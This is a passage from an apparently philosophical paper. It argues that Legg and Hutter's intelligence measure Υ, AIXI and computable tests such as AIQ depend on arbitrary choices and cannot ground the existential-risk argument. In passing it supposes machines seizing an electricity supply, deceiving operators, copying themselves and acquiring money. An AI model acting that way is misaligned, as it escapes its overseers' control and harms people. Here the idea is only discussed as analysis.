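Leike showed that, for any two agents A and B that behave differently, one computable environment favours A and another favours B. By extension, a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment favouring B ranks B higher, and another machine can rank A higher in the same way. So no ranking of A and B holds on every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that its choice of machine is arbitrary and then proves its main theorem for every machine. This is a common approach, but it cannot work for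 a ranking of two agents that behave differently.

Hibbard had already shown, as he reports in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that for any environment there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in that environment. Such a machine could treat the single digit 0 as the program for the chosen environment and require every other program to begin with a 1 followed by ten fixed digits. The chosen environment would then have a weight of one half, and all the others together would have a weight of less than 1/2000.

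**AIXI can score close to zero.** The version of AIXI designed for an ordinary machine has some first action, say up. Leike and Hutter define an environment that never gives any reward if the first action is up, and always gives full reward if it is anything else. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with down scores at least 0.999. The argument also works for the 2007 version of Υ if the environment gives a single reward of 1 instead of repeated rewards.

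With the same machine, no deterministic agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, although an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action can.

**Any computable policy can score close to the maximum under a suitable weighting of environments.** Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives most of the weight to an environment that punishes any departure from a chosen policy, such as always pressing the same button, and the rest to the ordinary mixture of environments.

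Suppose the odds in favour of the punishing environment are 100 to 1. As long as AIXI obeys, that environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so experience never changes the odds. AIXI expects pressing another button to earn at most about 0.01 on average, because there is only a 1 in 101 chance that it isn't in the punishing environment. It therefore keeps pressing the same button as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01. With more extreme odds, it behaves like the button-presser for all the steps that matter under the discount, so the two agents have nearly the same score. AIXI has the highest score on its own machine by definition, so the button-presser's score is close to the maximum.

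Leike and Hutter also use the argument to construct an AIXI that does badly. They start from a computable policy that scores close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Such a policy exists because a lookup table can copy the worst possible agent until the remaining steps barely affect the score. They then choose weights that make AIXI follow this policy, so it also scores close to the minimum on the ordinary machine.

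Leike and Hutter also describe a game in which the agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. If AIXI's weights favour a policy that predicts only every third digit correctly, AIXI gets a third of them right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. This doesn't happen if AIXI maximises only the next reward, since the threat of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

If rewards after some step m count for nothing, a machine can be chosen so that every agent gets the same score. Leike and Hutter construct one that reads the first m digits of each program as a list of the steps at which to swap the agent's two actions. When m is 1, this splits the weight of an environment that rewards up equally between that environment and a version that rewards down, so the agent's choice doesn't affect its score. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and Leike and Hutter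 consider it unnatural.

Requiring short translators to and from an ordinary machine wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior. Its machine can be simple to describe and, with odds of 100 to 1, needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. When Legg and Hutter proposed Υ, they mentioned attempts to identify the simplest universal machines. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt, by Markus Müller, failed. He looked for a stable set of probabilities for machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that none exists.

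In 2007 Legg and Hutter listed among the measure's advantages that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". In 2015 Leike and Hutter called it "entirely subjective". The proofs justify the later description if every universal machine is acceptable. Neither the proofs nor the invariance theorem shows whether two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents differently.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that this sensitivity could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have short programs. The paper also favours machines on which an agent's score changes sign if the agent treats rewards as punishments and vice versa. Like AIQ's reversed rewards, this prevents the button-presser from scoring high. But infinitely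 many machines meet this condition, and they can still favour different agents among those that learn from rewards.

### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) found a related conflict in the theory of prediction behind AIXI. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict the next digit of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the digits so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Critics object that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of machine and that no algorithm can compute them.

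Critics object that Solomonoff prediction depends on the choice of universal machine and is uncomputable. Defenders reply that the choice matters less and less as data accumulate, and that computable methods can approximate it. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because computable approximations of different Solomonoff predictors need not come to agree.

The first answer relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose Bob gives a positive probability to every event that Alice does. Alice can then be certain that her predictions and Bob's will converge as they see more of the same data. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition in both directions, because each gives every finite sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that the other gives it. This constant is enough for their predictions to converge, although it does little to constrain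 rankings.

Computable priors need not meet the condition. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can generate. As in Leike's argument about prediction, the program always outputs the digit that is less likely under the prior. Each digit has a probability of at most a half, so the whole sequence has probability zero. A different computable prior may give the same sequence a positive probability.

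Two very crude priors can make different predictions from the same data. P divides its probability equally between "all zeros" and "fair coin tosses", and Q divides it equally between "0 and 1 alternate" and "fair coin tosses". If the sequence is 010101 and so on, Q gives the alternating pattern a probability of 99.9 per cent after ten digits. P rules out "all zeros" at the second digit and then gives every digit a probability of a half, however long the pattern continues. Any Solomonoff predictor would learn to predict the alternation. Researchers can build much better approximations than P and Q, but Putnam's argument shows that each of them must miss some computable pattern.

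Neth combines this with a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If Alice gives a positive probability to something that Bob rules out, she must also give a positive probability that more shared data will drive them towards complete disagreement. A defender of Solomonoff prediction can therefore either keep the uncomputable priors, which converge but are unusable, or accept computable approximations and lose the guarantee that the arbitrary choice of machine will stop mattering.

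One response is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this excludes some computable patterns in advance, although the point of Solomonoff's method was to assume nothing beyond computability. Another response is that the approximations are only tools for estimating one's real, uncomputable probabilities. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have uncomputable probabilities.

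Sterkenburg goes further and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. By Putnam's argument, no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's theory requires only that a program can approximate the method from below, but Sterkenburg proves that no program can do even this for the theory's predictions.

He also argues that anyone who wants a prediction has to stop improving the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and cannot learn every computable pattern. If no computable rule does, it isn't clear how anyone could follow the procedure. He adds that, with a suitable machine and suitable limits, any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. P and Q therefore qualify, and researchers can't decide which methods to prefer by following the advice to approximate the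 ideal.

### From prediction to Υ

Neth's argument is about prediction, and only part of it applies to Υ.

Data can't remove the machine's effect on Υ, because Υ scores an agent from the start, before there are any data. Scoring agents after a long shared history wouldn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Suppose two testers with different machines watch an agent for a million steps in which it never presses a certain red button. They may agree closely about what will happen if it continues as before and still disagree completely about what the button does, which can affect the agent's score.

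Putnam's construction applies to environments. If a program can compute the probability that a substitute's weighted mixture of environments assigns to each percept, given the agent's actions, we can build an environment that always produces the percept least likely under the mixture. This environment is computable, but the mixture can't contain it with any fixed positive weight. AIQ leaves out such environments by discarding slow programs, and weights based on the speed prior shrink towards zero as the history gets longer.

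However, missing an environment in the long run may hardly affect the score. With the halving discount, rewards after step 20 contribute at most a millionth. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many histories of up to 20 steps, so a program could use a finite table of their weighted probabilities to give every agent's Υ to within about a millionth. Such a table exists, but no general method can calculate its entries, so two people with different entries would have no sure way to settle the disagreement. Neth's concern about permanent disagreement therefore becomes a concern that nobody can tell which substitute is accurate.

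| Step in Neth's argument | For prediction | For Υ |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of machine affects the result | Proved | Proved by Leike and Hutter |
| Enough data remove the effect | Proved, with probability 1 | No counterpart, since Υ scores agents before there are data |
| A computable version misses some computable pattern | Proved by Putnam | Follows from the same construction |
| Computable versions can disagree for ever | Proved by Nielsen and Stewart for some pairs | An inference, supported by invented cases such as A and B |

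The closest result to an observed reversal is Vadinský's finding that the order of agents on AIQ changed with other ranges of numbers, though this may reflect how he tuned the agents.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, offer a newer defence of Solomonoff's theory. They grant that simplicity depends on the language, and propose to measure how accessible information is to a particular observer. Writing out *Hamlet* takes many bits, but on a computer with internet access, a short command can fetch it. They call everything the observer already has an information vantage point, and give the reference machine access to it. If a better machine is available to the observer, the vantage point includes it, and a short instruction is enough to use it.

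Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can outperform this one by no more than the information about the data that its code contains and the vantage point lacks. For example, a predictor with next year's sports results in its code would do better, but nobody could write that code now. This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary, provided the task is prediction and there are plenty of data. It doesn't justify ranking agents by Υ, because the theorem still ignores a constant, and a few bits can reverse the order of two agents. Testers with different vantage points would also use different weights. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is still uncomputable.

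### Comparing agents without weights

Dropping complexity altogether might avoid both problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. The margin doesn't count, and simple environments have no special influence. Alexander objects that Υ depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex.

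With infinitely many voters, counting votes doesn't always produce a winner, so Alexander needs a rule that says which sets of environments are large enough to win. He uses an ultrafilter, a collection of winning sets that meets four conditions:

- The empty set doesn't win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
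- For every set, either the set or the rest of the environments wins.

These conditions make the comparison consistent. If A beats B in one winning set of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share. The shared environments also form a winning set, so A ranks above C.

One kind of ultrafilter lets a single environment decide every comparison. Alexander rejects this kind because, for any agent and any one environment, some other agent earns the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions and ignoring its own observations. He wants a free ultrafilter, in which no single environment can decide a comparison alone. Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out a comparable voting system with finitely many voters, but free ultrafilters exist when there are infinitely many.

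Free ultrafilters have advantages over Υ. If A beats B in all but finitely many environments, A ranks higher whichever free ultrafilter we use. Alexander also proves a theorem about teams that act as their first member when the first observation is an even number and as their second when it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. He leaves open whether this holds for Υ, but gives a reason for doubt. Suppose A does slightly worse than A′ after even observations and much better after odd ones, while B does slightly worse than B′ after odd observations and much better after even ones. On a measure that counts margins, A and B could each score higher than their rivals, but the team would use each of them only where it does worse.

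Dropping the weights still leaves an arbitrary choice, the ultrafilter. Suppose A beats B in every even-numbered environment and B beats A in every odd-numbered one. The ultrafilter determines whether the even numbers or the odd numbers are a winning set, and nothing in the definition favours either. Alexander acknowledges that different ultrafilters can reverse a ranking, and thinks this reflects different types of intelligence.

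If the voters include every computable environment, the disagreement extends to any two agents that behave differently. Leike's construction gives an environment that rewards the first agent's choice where the two diverge, and changing what that environment shows afterwards gives infinitely many more. The same construction gives infinitely many environments that favor the second agent. Every infinite set of environments belongs to some free ultrafilter, so the first agent ranks higher under one such ultrafilter and the second under another.

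The comparison is also further from computable than Υ. A program can produce rising lower bounds on Υ for a computable agent, at least in Leike's version, once somebody has chosen a reference machine, and any programming language will do. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give an explicit example, so a tester can't specify which comparison to approximate. Alexander describes Legg and Hutter's measure as "more computationally tractable" than his.

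## What each measure does to the premises

The measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so a defender of the argument for existential risk has to say which measure each premise uses. The defender could use Υ in every premise, one computable test in every premise, or a test for some claims and Υ for others. The most cautious option is to assert only what is true on every acceptable measure.

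### Υ in every premise

With Υ throughout, the argument that Müller and Cannon reconstructed becomes:

- Singularity claim: people can realistically expect a machine whose Υ is far higher than any human's, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: for any Υ that an agent can have and any final goal, there could be an agent with that Υ and that goal.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from a machine with a very high Υ.

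"Intelligence" has one meaning in this version, provided that the reference machine and the class of environments stay the same.

The agents that Υ scores get their rewards from the environment, so it isn't obvious what counts as their final goal. An agent that ignored its rewards and made paperclips would have a low Υ. Legg and Hutter mention a more accurate set-up, in which a separate goal system interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The same agent could then work for paperclips or for ecosystems, depending on its goal system. Müller and Cannon would ask whether a truly intelligent agent would go on accepting such a goal, but that question doesn't depend on whether Υ is computable. The orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, so defending it doesn't require measuring an actual one.

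The singularity claim is different because it includes a forecast about actual machines. The evidence for that forecast consists largely of test results, so the defender needs a bridge premise along these lines:

- A system of type S that scores at least s on test T very probably has a Υ above q, and no human has a Υ above q.

The second half is easy to overlook and harder to support than the first. A program that computes rising lower bounds on Υ can in principle confirm that a machine's Υ exceeds q, but it can never confirm that a person's Υ does not. The type S also matters, because a link that holds for small learning programs may not hold for language models.

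Premises of this kind link an unobservable property to an observable one. The philosopher Mario Bunge called them "indicator hypotheses", according to Hasok Chang's entry *Operationalism* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A bridge premise may be false, but it doesn't give any word a second meaning, so a defender who states one has replaced a fault in the logic with a claim that needs evidence. Müller and Cannon set a reasonable standard for such additions when they discuss moral relativism as a possible repair to the argument, expecting its supporters to state the assumption and justify it to some extent.

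Statistics could give a bridge premise some support. If testers sampled environments by the weights in Υ, they could calculate how far their estimate was likely to be from the true score. AIQ does this for its own weights, so testers would still have to show that the differences between AIQ and Υ hardly matter. Legg and Veness's experiment with a higher step limit offers a little evidence for this. Testers could also use agents' results in one set of environments to predict their results in slower or more complicated ones. If these predictions kept succeeding for many kinds of agent, the bridge premise would become more credible, although no experiment could cover all the environments that count toward Υ.

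The argument must also link a high Υ to the loss of control. Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But people would lose control in one environment, our world, which may have almost no weight in Υ. Even if a short program can describe the laws of physics, specifying one place in a universe of 10^90 bits can take about 300 more bits, which would give our surroundings a weight of about 10^(−90). The argument would have this gap even if Υ were computable.

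### The comparison with temperature

The history of temperature is the best argument for using Υ in this way. Like Υ, temperature had a definition that relied on a procedure nobody could carry out, and physicists learnt to measure it anyway. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book of that title, follows his account of how they did it.

Nobody has a list of real agents with their Υ against which to check a test, so a bridge premise has the same problem as early thermometers. To infer temperature from the height of a liquid, one needs the law that connects the two, and to check that law one must already know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). Early thermometers filled with different liquids all showed 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when mercury stood at 50, alcohol stood at 44 and water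 at 26, as NYU reports.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got further by checking only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This ruled out the mercury thermometer but didn't prove that the air thermometer was right.

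William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He based it on the Carnot engine, an ideal engine that turns heat into work without friction and without letting heat flow between bodies at different temperatures. His 1854 definition set the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. If the engine takes in 400 units at the hot end and gives out 300 at the cold end, the hot end's absolute temperature is four thirds of the cold end's.

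Nobody can build a Carnot engine, so Thomson connected his definition of absolute temperature to something people could build. In theory, a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show the absolute temperature exactly. An ideal gas also stays at the same temperature when forced through a narrow opening. Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through one and used their slight cooling to calculate how far the gases were from ideal. An air thermometer was wrong by at most 0.04 of a degree at the points they calculated between freezing and boiling, and by about 0.4 at 300 degrees.

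The calculation looks circular because the correction formula contains the absolute temperature it is supposed to find. In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this by putting the air thermometer's reading into the formula, correcting that reading, and repeating the process with the corrected one. In the version NYU gives, a gas at normal pressure near the boiling point of water needs a correction of about 0.05 per cent. If the reading put into the formula is wrong by a whole degree, the correction is wrong by only about a thousandth of a degree, so the error almost disappears after one round.

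The concept of absolute temperature changed as well as the instruments. In 1848 Thomson had proposed a different absolute scale, on which 200°C on the air thermometer was about 180. He replaced it after Joule convinced him that engines convert some of the heat into work. So a definition that nobody can carry out does not prevent measurement if a theory predicts how far real instruments depart from it. Scientists may also legitimately adjust the definition along the way.

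For Υ, no such theory exists. The Joule–Thomson experiment measured the size of the error, but we can't tell from the lower bounds on Υ how far they are from the true value. Researchers could repeatedly correct a test and still not know whether they were getting closer. Uncomputability matters here because it rules out any general method of calculating the error. It doesn't rule out a bound on the error for some limited class of agents, but nobody has found one for agents of practical interest.

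Temperature and Υ differ even more in how well the order of readings is established. Thomson's two scales put bodies in the same order, and his later definition leaves only the size of a degree to choose, which can't change that order. Changing the reference machine for Υ can reverse the order of two agents. Physicists could also check the order of temperatures without a thermometer, by putting two bodies in contact and seeing which one warmed up. This would reveal the fault in a water thermometer, whose reading falls as it warms from 0 to 4°C because water contracts. Testers have no similar check for Υ. Competition between agents can't provide one, because A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A, whereas scores on Υ can't form a cycle.

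A test of agents can be checked against itself, as Regnault checked instruments, and Vadinský's repetition of the AIQ experiments comes close to such a check. Most of the scores held up on new programs, but changing the range of numbers in the environments changed how the agents ranked, much as changing the glass changed the readings of mercury thermometers.

The two fields also developed in opposite order. Thomson wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) that practical thermometry was as complete as anyone could desire and that only its theory was lacking. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence before anyone had a good instrument for measuring it.

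Measuring temperature beyond the range of every existing thermometer is a closer parallel, because testers will have to judge machines beyond the range of human ability. In the eighteenth century, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, the result for his air furnace was 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it reaches a bright red heat, while Wedgwood's figures put its melting point at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Neither extra fuel nor a stronger draught could account for such a rise.

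Daniell had no reliable thermometer for that range either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he could criticise the scale because everyone knew some rough facts that held at all temperatures, such as that a steady fire heats a crucible steadily. We have similar rough knowledge about abilities. People can check a proof that none of them could have found, and rightly count it as a sign of ability. But this knowledge is about a task people care about, and it has no known connection to the weights that make up most of Υ.

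Philosophers disagree about whether Thomson's adjustments discovered anything that was already there. Chang holds that an abstract concept has no values until scientists succeed in connecting it to real operations. Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that adjustments like these can still reveal stable features of the world that don't depend on our interests. For Υ, the mathematics settles part of the dispute, because a fully specified program has a definite score before anyone estimates it. Chang's view fits people better, since someone has to decide which rule for acting represents a person before there is anything to score.

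### Truth conditions and evidence

A defender of Υ can reply that the premises don't need a bridge. Whether an argument is valid depends on what its words mean, and a sentence can be true even if nobody can check it. For example, the number of fish in the Atlantic on the day Julius Caesar died was either odd or even. When the American physicist Percy Bridgman complained that general relativity wasn't closely enough connected with things physicists could do and measure, Albert Einstein similarly answered that not every assertion in a physical theory has to be independently testable.

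This reply answers the charge of equivocation, and it is enough for the orthogonality thesis, which is about what could exist. The singularity claim needs more, because it describes superintelligent machines as a realistic prospect, and truth conditions alone give us no reason to expect such machines.

Evidence can bear on Υ even though no algorithm computes it, and a true claim that a computable agent's Υ exceeds q can be confirmed in a finite time. The principle that a premise on which no evidence could bear cannot support a forecast is hard to dispute, but it therefore doesn't quite apply to Υ. The forecast that some machine will have a Υ above q by 2040 is weak because it rules out hardly any observation, and Karl Popper measured a statement's empirical content by what it rules out. If nobody has confirmed such a score by then, the search may have been too short.

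To make the forecast testable, the defender must add a premise that a machine with a Υ above q would probably score at least s, because the bridge premise given above is only that a high score indicates a high Υ. A series of machines that all scored below s would then count against the forecast. The added premise needs separate support, since a machine could have a high Υ and do badly on a particular test.

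Bridgman came to accept concepts that nobody could measure directly, as long as they connected at least two measurable things. Υ could meet this standard if it explained why agents that do well on one test also do well on quite different ones. If it only connected the scores on a single test with the loss of control, the defender could leave it out and argue directly from the scores.

### One computable test in every premise

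Bridgman's early position would have led to a much simpler remedy. His laboratory created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and at these pressures every known gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways to measure them. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". If intelligence is whatever a certain test measures, no bridge is necessary. With AIQ as the test, the premises become:

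- Singularity claim: people can realistically expect a machine whose AIQ, over 100,000 cycles in BF programs with cells that hold 0 to 4, is far higher than any human's, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: a machine with any AIQ could have any final goal.

"Intelligence" has one meaning here too, and testers can estimate the score of any program they can run for long enough, but they can't do this for people. At four seconds a cycle, the time the anYnt researchers allowed, a person would need more than four and a half days without sleep for each environment, and about 127 years for 10,000 environments. Testers could use shorter episodes, but this would change what the premises mean.

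The second half of the singularity claim is the bigger problem. It is now the claim that humans would lose control of a machine because it is much better than they are at finding out which of five numbers earns a reward. The reasons people give for expecting to lose control, such as that a chess machine might seize the electricity supply to win more games, have no obvious connection to this skill. A high AIQ may make such behaviour more likely, but someone would have to show that, so the argument still needs a bridge, though at a different point.

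A defender could choose a better test, perhaps one that measured whether a machine could deceive its operators, copy itself and acquire money. The singularity claim would then be about abilities that are obviously relevant to control. But "intelligence" would just be a name for those abilities, and the argument would be clearer without the word. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, although they don't attribute this to superintelligence.

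The philosopher Donald Gillies also pointed out that if a test defines a concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the test is valid. The anYnt researchers could not then have said that their prototype failed to capture the difference between Q-learning and a university researcher. Another consequence, which Bridgman accepted, is that with more than one set of operations "we have more than one concept". He argued, for example, that distance means something different for a star light years away than for a goalpost 100 metres away. By this standard, AIQ over 1,000 cycles and AIQ over 100,000 cycles are separate concepts, and each improvement to the test produces another. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that so many concepts would be unmanageable and would prevent a simple, unified account of what we observe.

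Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his statement had gone too far when taken out of context. Psychologists kept a milder version, in which an operational definition is a provisional tool for specifying what a researcher will count as a sign of hunger or memory in a given experiment. A defender can use AIQ this way, but then AIQ is evidence of something else, and the argument again needs a bridge premise.

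### A test for the data and Υ for the generality

The most tempting approach is to use whichever measure suits the claim. Test scores rise on a graph that anyone can extrapolate, while Υ covers every computable environment and so sounds like the kind of ability that could defeat human attempts at control. Written out in full, the argument then contains these steps:

- On present trends, machines will soon score far higher than any human on test T.
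- Humans would not be able to control a machine whose Υ is far higher than any human's.
- A machine with any Υ could have any final goal.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from the machines that will soon exist.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first step is about one quantity and the next two are about another. This equivocation is harder to notice than the one Müller and Cannon found, since a test and the quantity it estimates often share a name. The first two steps also come from a single premise, the singularity claim, so a word's meaning can change within one sentence. Bridgman warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff" when we extend a word to new situations.

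Doctors often reason in a similar way, usually without harm. If a thermometer shows 40°C, they conclude that the patient is in danger, because a body temperature of 40°C is dangerous. This works because they know that thermometers are accurate when used properly. If the patient has just dipped the thermometer in a cup of tea, it still shows 40°C and a body temperature of 40°C is still dangerous, but the conclusion can be false.

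Replacing Υ with a substitute can change which agent scores higher. If a person behaved like agent A in the earlier example with the environments Slow and Fast, and a machine behaved like agent B, the machine would score higher under Kt but the person would score higher under the weights used in Υ. Someone who measured them using Kt and then reasoned about Υ would wrongly conclude that the machine was more intelligent in the sense the argument relied on.

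The 2026 report avoids some of this with a disclaimer that its use of Υ isn't literal, but a reader who combines its forecasts and theorems in one argument will still make the mistake. Adding a premise that connects T to Υ corrects it and turns this approach into the consistent use of Υ described above.

### Only what every acceptable measure supports

The last approach is to call one agent more intelligent than another only if it scores higher on every acceptable measure. Häggström adopts a version of this in a footnote, where increasing an agent's intelligence means increasing it on at least one dimension without reducing it on any other. The premises become:

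- Singularity claim: people can realistically expect a machine that outscores every human on every acceptable measure, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: for any final goal, there could be such a machine with that goal.

If "more intelligent" means scoring higher on every acceptable measure, it has the same meaning in both premises, and an opponent can't escape the conclusion by choosing a different acceptable measure. But the argument then covers fewer machines. If a machine outscores every human on nine measures and scores slightly below one person on the tenth, neither premise applies to it, even if it is dangerous. The defender also has to give up the claim that the machine is *far* more intelligent, unless each measure comes with its own account of what a large difference is, because the measures can agree on an order but have no common unit.

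The argument then depends on which measures are acceptable. If they include Υ on every universal reference machine, no agent outranks another that behaves differently, so no machine could meet the description in the singularity claim. If they include Υ on a few ordinary programming languages, the defender needs a bridge premise for each language. If they include only computable tests, the defender needs no bridge to Υ but has to explain why those tests and no others are acceptable. The set of measures also has to stay fixed throughout the argument, because adding one can remove a machine from the scope of the premises.

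Even for a short list of computable tests, there is little evidence of how people score, since neither the AIQ nor the SuperARC experiments had human participants. People and Q-learning scored nearly the same on the anYnt prototype, so if the list includes it, neither ranks above the other.
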